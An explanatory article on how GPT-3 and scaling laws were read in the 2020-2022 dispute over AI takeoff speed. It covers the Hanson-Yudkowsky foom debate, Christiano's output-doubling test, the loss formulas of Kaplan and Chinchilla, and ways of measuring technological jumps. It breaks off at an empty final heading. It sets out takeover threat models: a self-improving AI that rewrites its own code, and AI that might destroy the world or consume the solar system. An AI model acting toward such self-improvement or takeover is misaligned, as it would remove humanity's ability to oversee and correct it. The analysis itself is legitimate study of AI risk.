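# How GPT-3 and neural scaling laws were read in the dispute over AI takeoff speed, 2020 to 2022

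## The takeoff dispute before GPT-3, and what a language model's loss measures

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about how long this transition would take. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think that slightly weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal years before very powerful AI exists. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think that AI will go from having limited effect to having overwhelming ability with little warning.

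Until 2020 both camps argued mostly from analogies with the Industrial Revolution, the first aeroplanes and the evolution of humans from apes. Then researchers at OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the computation used to train it grows. A few months later they presented GPT-3, a model about a hundred times the size of its predecessor. It extended the curve and gained abilities that few people had forecast, and both camps took the result as support for their view.

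### One self-improving system, or many small advances

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the sudden view. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was its most persistent early critic. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about it in late 2008 and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

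Yudkowsky started from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing intelligent machines could design an even better one, and so on. He pictured a small team of programmers, working alone, who combine a few deep insights of their own with other scientists' published work to build an AI that can rewrite its own code. Once that AI could make large, sustained improvements to itself, its ability would climb to near the limits of its hardware. He called this "foom".

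Two beliefs made the story plausible to him. First, he thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the way a mind is organised for learning, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. A well-designed mind would then need less data and fewer computing operations than a human, little enough for a small team to supply. Second, he saw nothing special about the human level. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and human reasoning has many visible faults that a designer could correct.

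In 2008, Hanson took Yudkowsky's claim to be that one AI could grow within about a week from unimportant to able to take over the world, an improvement he put at about twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected some years of work to bring the AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the foom lasted two years instead of a week.

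Hanson accepted that machines would transform the economy. He counted three earlier jumps in the growth rate (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and thought another was possible. However, he doubted that one small project could outgrow everybody else put together. Northern Europe gained from industrialising first, but other places copied it and traded with it. By his account, farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them.

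His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built a working hypertext system and showed the first computer mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart had planned for this loop, in which tools help their makers build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need, besides a few key insights, thousands of small ones that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

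After the live debate, Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) reduced the disagreement to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a few large ones remain, the first team to find one might use it to find the next and get far ahead of the others. If most of the value lies in many small innovations and a vast stock of specific knowledge, no team can get ahead this way. Hanson expected the second, and he thought future superintelligences would owe their breadth mainly to knowledge and computing resources, and only a little to new architecture. He still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

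This is a disagreement about fact, but in 2008 no AI was general enough to provide evidence on it. Each man argued from a precedent that he could not give the other a reason to accept. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brains produced a species that dominates the planet. Hanson answered that language and culture explain the same step without any great gain in brain architecture.

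### The four-year test

Hanson's version of gradualism came with many other claims, including an expectation that the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, observes that machine learning then progressed much faster than brain copying, and that Paul Christiano took over the gradualist case. Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, published the blog post *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018. It gave a testable condition for gradual takeoff, which the earlier debate had lacked.

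The condition concerns world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces. Christiano predicted a "complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the condition, because it also lies inside a four-year span in which output doubles.

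World output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. A doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and a doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting a period of growth far faster than any on record, long enough for people to notice and respond, followed by much faster growth. As of 2026, neither doubling has occurred.

He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims hold, no lab can build an overwhelmingly powerful AI in an otherwise ordinary world, because one nearly as powerful will already have changed it.

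A comment, apparently Christiano's, under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple calculation to show roughly where the line between passing and failing the test falls. Suppose that AI output adds to human output, that human output is 1 unit, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit. Over those four years the total grew from about 1.01 to 2, slightly less than a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output covers the difference. Under these assumptions, an AI sector that triples every year just about passes, while one that grows tenfold every year fails.

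Christiano never treated the outcome as certain. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the comment, the probability on this test rises from 30% at the time of the original post to between 40% and 50%.

In an online chat in September 2021, after working through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, Yudkowsky accepted the test and predicted the opposite result (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody dies. He granted that a slightly worse AI always exists beforehand, in some sense, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect.

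He also had a reason to expect the test to fail that has little to do with how AI ability grows. Economic output depends on what regulators and customers allow. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if design was never the bottleneck, and he has said that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car. This is a weakness of the four-year test, because AI ability could rise smoothly for years while laws and habits limit its economic effect, and the takeoff would then count as sudden under the test.

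### Why the dispute concerns the time before superintelligence

Christiano wrote that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the years leading up to superintelligent AI. They do not disagree much about what such an AI could do once it exists. Christiano expects weaker AI to have already upended industry, war and politics by the time the decisive systems arrive, while Yudkowsky thinks they may arrive in a world much like the present one.

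Alexander explains why takeoff speed matters to people concerned with safety. In a gradual takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes fatal. Researchers can test systems slightly below human ability and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to react, though no single actor controls the outcome. A sudden takeoff would leave almost no room for trial and error, so the technical safety work would have to be done beforehand. Whoever built the first such system might also control everything that followed. People who expect a slower takeoff therefore have more reason to work on institutions and policy.

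Many readers take the older label "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far away, but Christiano meant that AI would have a larger impact on the world sooner. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the label for this reason and suggests replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's wording because "sooner" meant sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, which was itself in dispute. He pointed out that, measured from 2021, people with gradual views usually expected the large effects to come later than he did.

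*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines a takeoff as continuous if ability rises without sudden jumps, even when the gap between mildly and extremely transformative AI is short. Someone could believe takeoff will be continuous in this sense and still expect little time to react.

### Next-word prediction, loss and few-shot tasks

No one in 2020 could check any of this against world output. What OpenAI's researchers had measured was how well language models predict text.

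A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows at each point, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the correct next token is already in the text.

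The loss is the average penalty for these predictions. For each token the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Suppose the text is "the old dog sat down", and treat each word as one token. After "the old dog", the model gives "sat" a probability of 1/4. After "the old dog sat", it gives "down" a probability of 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 2 bits and 1 bit, and the loss over the two words is their average, 1.5 bits. Each halving of the probability on the right word adds one bit to its penalty. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give the same quantity in units called nats, and 1.5 bits is about 1.04 nats.

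Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, here about 2.83. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 2.83 options would have the same perplexity. Bits per character is the total penalty divided by the number of characters in the text. "Sat down" has eight characters with the space, so 3 bits come to 0.375 bits per character. This measure helps when comparing two models, which may split text into different tokens and so have losses per token that are hard to compare.

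If a larger model gives both words a probability of 1/2, its loss is 1 bit, its perplexity is 2 and its score is 0.25 bits per character. All three numbers measure the same improvement. The loss cannot reach zero on ordinary writing, because no person or model could always predict the next word.

A downstream task is one that the model was not trained on directly, such as adding two numbers, translating a sentence or answering a question about history. The older way to make a language model do such a task was to train it further on thousands of examples. In the few-shot method, the user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, without changing the model's internal numbers. A prompt might hold three English words, each with its French translation, and end on a fourth English word. If the model's most probable continuation is the right French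 word, it has done the task. GPT-3's few-shot scores were the main surprise of 2020.

Loss is an average over every word the model predicts, so "of" counts as much as the digit that completes a sum. A fall in loss therefore does not show which predictions improved. To use GPT-3 as evidence about takeoff, a writer has to infer ability on tasks from loss, and then effects on the world from that ability. Most of the disputes between 2020 and 2022 were over those two inferences.

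### The people and the texts

Apart from Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson, the main participants wrote largely on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum for much of the discussion of AI risk. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the most forceful case that scale alone would keep producing general ability. Another pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, was far less impressed by GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, had been sorting out the competing definitions of takeoff shortly before GPT-3 appeared. Lukas Finnveden tried to extrapolate GPT-3's task scores to larger models, and Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, asked how much bigger a model the large technology companies could already afford.

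The principal texts, in order of date:

- January 2020: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gives formulas for loss.
- May 2020: Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper.
- May 2020: Gwern Branwen, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and nostalgebraist, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*.
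- July 2020: Andy Jones, *Are we in an AI overhang?*
- December 2020: Lukas Finnveden, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.
- November 2021: publication of the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano.
- April 2022: Scott Alexander's summary of their disagreement.
- June 2022: Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, on abilities that appear in large models and are absent from smaller ones.

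## What the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper measured

OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws measured how far a language model's loss falls as the model, its training text and its training compute grow. The company's May paper, on GPT-3, extended that measurement to a much larger model and also scored the model on more than two dozen sets of tasks. The loss fell smoothly, but some task scores did not rise smoothly.

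### How Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points. The researchers kept 660 million of these tokens out of training and measured the loss on them, so that a model could not improve its result by memorising its training text.

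"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" varied the size of the model, the amount of training text (from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion), the compute, and the shape of the network. It estimated compute at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed in training, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

A transformer's loss depended almost entirely on its size, how long it trained and how much text it trained on. Its shape made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 48 narrower layers. The LSTM, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later ones.

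### Three power laws

The results fitted three formulas, one each for the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the compute $C$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Loss is measured in nats per token and compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations.

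Each formula is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor lowers the loss by the same percentage from any starting point. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The parameter formula holds only when text is plentiful and the model trains nearly until it stops improving. If researchers keep enlarging the model without adding text, each doubling in size soon lowers the loss by much less than 5%. The data formula holds only when the model is large enough to use all the data, and the compute formula only when researchers choose the best model size for the available compute.

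The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law over six, and the data law over slightly more than two, so the data law has the weakest support. Power laws fitted the points much better than logarithms did, though Kaplan and colleagues left out single-layer networks, which make a lump at the small end of the graph. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. They had no theory to explain the formulas, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

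The paper also recommended that, for each tenfold increase in compute, developers make the model about five times larger and the training text only about twice as long. In the paper's words, "Big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI followed this advice when it built GPT-3.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas would fail at some point, and they estimated where. They advised increasing the training text only slowly as compute grows. Their data formula sets a minimum loss for a given amount of text, and if the text grows that slowly, their compute formula eventually predicts a loss below that minimum. The formulas start to conflict at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They called these figures highly uncertain, by as much as a factor of ten in either direction, and thought that point was still far off. Four months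 later GPT-3 used more than a third of the estimated compute.

### What a hundred times more compute does to the loss

Take a training run of 36.4 petaflop-days. The compute formula gives a loss of 2.22 nats. A hundred times more compute, 3,640 petaflop-days, gives

$$2.22 \times 100^{-0.050} = 2.22 \times 0.794 = 1.76$$

The loss falls by about 21%. Perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss in nats) falls from 9.2 to 5.8, so the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 11% to about 17%.

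Another hundredfold increase would reduce the loss by the same 21%, to 1.40. The absolute gain shrinks each time, from 0.46 nats to 0.36. Halving the loss takes an increase of $2^{20}$, or about a millionfold.

A developer pays a hundred times as much to cut the loss by only a fifth, but the gain is predictable. The developer can estimate the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones before training it. The value of that reduction depends on how much of the loss could ever be removed, and Kaplan's formulas do not include that quantity.

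### The part of the loss that nobody can remove

As compute grows without limit, Kaplan's compute formula goes to zero, which the loss on ordinary text cannot do. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, handled this by adding a constant:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ can stand for parameters, compute or data. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how inherently unpredictable the data are. The other term is the reducible loss, the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and only this term follows a power law.

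The group, again at OpenAI, applied this formula to about 100 million web images shrunk to tiny sizes, some 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems, and it fitted all of them. The compute exponents were 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics, all higher than the 0.048 for language. The language figure is somewhat understated by comparison, because it describes the whole loss and the others describe only the reducible part.

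The significance of a small improvement depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 nats. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the model has closed 13% of the gap between its loss and that floor. If it is 1.6, the model has closed half of the gap. Henighan and colleagues found evidence that the last part of the gap matters in practice. They further trained image models of different sizes to name the object in a picture. The larger models made fewer mistakes, following a smooth power law, even where their original loss had nearly stopped falling.

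Researchers could not estimate the lowest possible prediction error for language, even with results from the largest models. So in 2020 nobody knew whether GPT-3 was close to the best possible predictor of text.

The same paper also found that larger models did better on mathematics problems harder than those in training only to the extent that they did better on the training problems. Size gave no additional help with the harder problems, which is a reason not to expect too much from it.

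### GPT-3 and seven smaller models

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web, with smaller shares from books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages like those Kaplan's group had used.

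The models all trained on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to size. At six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations, or 3,640 petaflop-days. The next largest model needed 268 petaflop-days.

The GPT-3 paper plotted the loss of the eight models and of six much smaller ones against compute. GPT-3 extended the January trend by two orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". Henighan and colleagues list a compute exponent of 0.048 for this series, very close to the earlier 0.050. At GPT-3's compute, the January formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats and the later one gives 1.73. The two groups of models were trained on different mixtures of text, so the close match in loss may be partly luck. The close match between the exponents is better evidence,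 and the 2020 claim of a continuing trend rests on it.

This trend is measured against compute rather than time, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 was ahead of the progress one would have expected by May 2020. The answer to that depends on the measure of progress.

### Arithmetic by model size

To test whether the models could do something they were unlikely to have copied from the web, Brown and colleagues gave them arithmetic problems in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?". They used ten types of problem and randomly generated 2,000 of each. The prompt could contain up to fifty solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right.

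The table gives the few-shot scores, with fifty examples in the prompt, beside the loss. The losses come from the compute formula for the GPT-3 series, calculated at each model's training compute. The formula assumes that compute is used efficiently, but the small models trained on far more text than was efficient for their size, so their real losses were somewhat higher than those shown.

| Parameters | Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss on the fitted curve (nats) | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
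|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 2.45 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 1.35% |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 2.33 | 4.1% | 0.45% | 2.9% |
| 760 million | 15.8 | 2.25 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 2.19 | 4.5% | 0.55% | 2.85% |
| 2.7 billion | 55.2 | 2.12 | 8.9% | 0.75% | 4.25% |
| 6.7 billion | 139 | 2.03 | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 268 | 1.97 | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.05% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 1.73 | 100% | 80.4% | 29.2% |

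From the 6.7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, the loss on the curve falls by 3%, similar to the drop at every earlier step, while the score on two-digit addition rises from 12% to 56%. Over the last step, the loss falls by 12% and the score on three-digit addition rises from 8% to 80%. The first six rows alone would have given little reason to expect a model that could add three-digit numbers.

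GPT-3 also scored 98.9% on two-digit subtraction and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. It scored about 25% on four-digit problems and 9 to 10% on five-digit ones. Memorisation explains very little of this. The researchers searched the training text and found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of its three-digit subtractions. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating.

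There are two reasons to be careful with the shape of these curves. Each of the first seven models is between about 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the seventh. Brown and colleagues trained nothing in between, so the data cannot show whether three-digit addition arrived abruptly at some size or improved steadily across the gap. Two-digit addition did rise sharply within a single doubling. The scores also depend on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of two-digit additions right with one solved example, 55.5% with fifty, and 15.4% with none. A different choice of prompt would have moved the steep part of the curve.

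Arithmetic was also unusual among the tasks in the paper. Scores on most tasks, including trivia questions, rose fairly smoothly with model size, and every model failed at least one task, recovering words that had been spelled backwards.

The smooth loss and the steep arithmetic scores are compatible, because the answers to sums are too small a fraction of all text to visibly move the average. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this in January. They noted that you cannot tell from an economy's steady growth which inventions lie behind it, and warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Later, people who expected a gradual takeoff cited the smooth loss, while people who expected a sudden one cited results like the three-digit sums.

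### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Most of the large models that followed GPT-3 also trained on about 300 billion tokens, and their developers used extra compute to make them larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked again how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. The team, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to train each size of model for several different lengths of time and pick out the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, try many model sizes within each, and find the size at which the loss was lowest. For the last estimate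 they fitted a formula to all the results together:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last term is the loss added by finite data. The formula can be used to find the lowest loss for any given compute budget.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate as each other when the compute budget grows. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan's advice amounted to making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text, while the new advice was to increase both by a factor of about 3.2.

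Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the schedule that sets the size of training steps. Training adjusts a model in large steps at first and smaller steps towards the end. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its models, however much text they were trained on. Halfway through such a schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there, so the earlier analysis underrated shorter runs. Kaplan's models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly at larger scales.

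The team then tested this finding on a full-size model, Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

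Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The difference between the two approaches grows with compute. With 100 times GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's advice leads to about 5 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla's to about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. A forecaster who uses Chinchilla's ratio also has to ask where 10 trillion tokens of good text would come from.

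In the Chinchilla results, loss still fell as a power of compute, as it had in the 2020 work, but the recipe that OpenAI had derived from its 2020 fits turned out to be wasteful. That recipe lasted about two years. Changing it lowered a model's loss and raised its scores with no additional compute. This matters for the takeoff dispute because extrapolating the 2020 curve assumes a fixed way of using compute, and a discovery like this moves the curve. Parameter count also became a poor way to rank models, since the best of these models was the smallest.

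### The laws in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the form of the law and revised its details. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several studies after Kaplan's that add a constant to the power law because it fits better. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tries to replicate Hoffmann's results, rebuilding part of the data and re-examining the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues claimed for their estimates. The precise numbers are less settled than the general rule. Even in Hoffmann's own paper, the fitted formula put the best model size for Gopher's training compute at 40 billion parameters, below Chinchilla's 70 billion.

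The general rule has become standard, and *EfficientLLM*, a 2025 survey, still gives it as "scale model size and data in tandem". But the rule only covers how to reach the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Commercial developers also pay to run the model each time someone uses it, and smaller models cost less to run. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore do better with a smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends, even if another model would have reached a lower loss on the same training budget.

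The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" because different experimental conditions can give different slopes, so a law fitted under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Kaplan and colleagues attached a similar caution to their own formulas. After six years of use, the laws have held up well as summaries of experiments and as a planning tool, but there is still no theorem from which to derive how the curve will continue.

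### From loss to dates, abilities and effects

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the amount of compute, but it does not include time. With the exponent of 0.050, the loss falls by about 11% a year if developers multiply their compute by ten every year, and by 21% at once if one developer multiplies it by a hundred in a single project. Both cases lie on the same curve, so its smoothness is not enough for a gradual takeoff, because how fast developers move along it depends on how much compute they choose to use. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 series was this kind of choice.

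In January 2020, a careful reader of Kaplan's paper could have used its formulas to predict the loss of a 175-billion-parameter model quite well, but not to predict that the model would get 80% of three-digit additions right or fail the reversed-words task. Those predictions also require knowing how loss relates to performance on each task, which researchers have to measure task by task.

Loss is even further removed from a model's effects on the world. Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff concerns the growth of world output, which depends on what a model costs to run, who may use it and what they do with it. GPT-3's loss would have been the same if OpenAI had never let anyone outside the company use it.

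## Whether GPT-3 was a jump, and by which measure

Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends on the measure. It was far larger than any earlier model, but its loss was almost exactly on the trend line relating loss to compute in smaller models. Writers in 2020 and 2021 often called progress "continuous" without saying which measure they meant, which explains some of their disagreement.

### Five kinds of continuity

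Progress is continuous in compute if each increase in training compute brings the improvement expected from the earlier trend. Scaling laws describe this kind of continuity, which doesn't depend on dates. Progress is continuous in calendar time if each year's best system beats the previous year's by about the usual margin.

Progress can also be continuous in spending, if the budgets of the largest projects grow steadily, or in task scores, if models improve steadily at tasks such as arithmetic and translation. The last measure is economic effect, which Christiano's four-year test uses. GPT-3 continued earlier trends by some of these measures and was a jump by others. The table uses model size as a proxy for spending, because larger models cost more to train.

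| Graph | Where GPT-3 falls | Smooth or abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against training compute | Almost on the line that fits models with a hundredth of its compute | Smooth |
| Size of the largest language model against date | 175 billion parameters, a few months after a record of 17 billion | Abrupt |
| Best score on a standard text benchmark against date | One or two years early, by Matthew Barnett's estimate | Mildly abrupt |
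| Task scores against model size | Trivia scores rose fairly steadily, while three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% in the last step | Depends on the task |
| Revenue from language models against date | From roughly nothing to a little | Abrupt, but far too small to affect world output |

A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post that estimates how often technologies make sudden jumps, called the idea of continuity almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The commenter argued that with enough archive work and hindsight, somebody can always find a quantity that rose smoothly. Coronavirus case counts, for example, follow a smooth line on a graph, yet few people would say the pandemic felt continuous. The commenter proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups who had to make decisions. European ships may have improved gradually,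 but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden.

The post's author replied that he had counted some developments as jumps even though they came in smooth steps. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but he counted it because state funding sped up the work so much that German submarines soon became much less effective.

The commenter's question is closer to what matters in the takeoff dispute, which is how much warning people get, but it is much harder to answer with a number.

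### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has a way of putting a number on a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* expresses it as the years of progress, at the earlier rate, that a single advance delivered at once. If the old record was $x_0$, the new one is $x_1$, and the record had been rising by $r$ a year, then

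$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r}$$

If a record has been rising by 2 points a year and a new machine raises it by 30, that is 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record has been growing by a constant percentage each year, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.

Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends heavily on the curve one fits to past progress. The SS *Great Eastern*, for example, was a nineteenth-century civilian steamship far larger than any ship before it. Compared with the growth of the Royal Navy's largest warships, it was about 400 years ahead of its time if their size grew exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising.

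Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported that AI Impacts had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that abruptly and clearly beat the trend before them. But AI Impacts chose the trends partly because people had suggested they might contain jumps, so the sample is weak evidence of how common jumps are in technology generally. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a single advance rarely delivers more than about ten years of progress. It finds the arguments that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability) will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

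The LessWrong post tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. It judged that 12 had made a big jump and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The guess of a third was reasonable, since a commenter from AI Impacts wrote that the group had already examined eight of the fifty, nearly all of which the post had marked as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. For AI, the post raised the estimate to about 30%, "perhaps because GPT-3 was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

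The years-of-progress measure is easy to apply to model size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft's Turing NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, about eleven times as many in a year. At that pace, the next tenfold increase would have taken most of another year. GPT-3 reached 175 billion in three or four months, so it was about eight months early. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, but even if GPT-3 was two or three times as early as this estimate, it would fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

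A ten-year threshold suits slower-growing technologies such as steamships better than AI, though, because when a quantity grows very quickly, even an enormous jump amounts to only a few years of progress. A commenter on the post calculated that a sudden ten-thousandfold rise in spending on a single AI project would put it slightly under four years ahead, at the rate at which training compute had been growing. If compute had been doubling only once a year, the same rise would have equaled 13 years of progress and passed the threshold. Four years is also the length of the slower doubling in Christiano's test. A jump too small for AI Impacts to count could therefore eliminate all the warning that a gradual takeoff is supposed to give.

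### A jump that money bought

A commenter objected to the post's remark about GPT-3. OpenAI had noticed that language models followed a scaling law, the commenter wrote, and had built a bigger model to see whether the law would still hold, which it did. The commenter added that by the usual measures, such as perplexity, GPT-3 looked like "an almost central example of continuous progress".

Another commenter thought the question should be decided by how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity reached on large collections of internet text, and by how long the training had taken, rather than by the scaling law or OpenAI's expectations. One of the two was measuring progress against compute and the other against time. A further reply was about model size. GPT-3 was ten times as big as Microsoft's model and had followed it within months, which might break the trend in size even though the charts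 in OpenAI's paper showed no break in loss.

The objector admitted to not having the exact numbers, but drew a distinction that gradualists have relied on since. In a technological jump, a new method gets far more out of the same resources. In a resource jump, somebody spends far more on a method whose returns are already known. The objector thought resource jumps were easier to predict, because one can estimate how much companies are able and willing to spend. The objector doubted that GPT-3 was even a resource jump, and thought any jump in spending on language models had probably come in 2018 or 2019.

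Someone pointed out that several discontinuities on AI Impacts' list had also come from sudden increases in resources. The objector agreed and only wanted to distinguish these from the others.

Anyone who knew how much compute OpenAI would use could already estimate GPT-3's loss well from Kaplan's formulas, so a forecaster only had to guess the size of the budget. Budgets are easier to guess than undiscovered ideas, and a rival who sees the result can copy it by spending the same amount.

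The distinction matters much less to people who have to prepare for AI, because a system that arrives two years early leaves them two years less to do so, whatever the reason. Spending also has thresholds. Yudkowsky argues in his comments on *Takeoff Speeds* that the slightly worse AI may not be "the exciting result which led to a boardroom decision to go all in". If companies decide this way, budgets can stay flat while models slowly improve, and then rise all at once.

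### Barnett's chart

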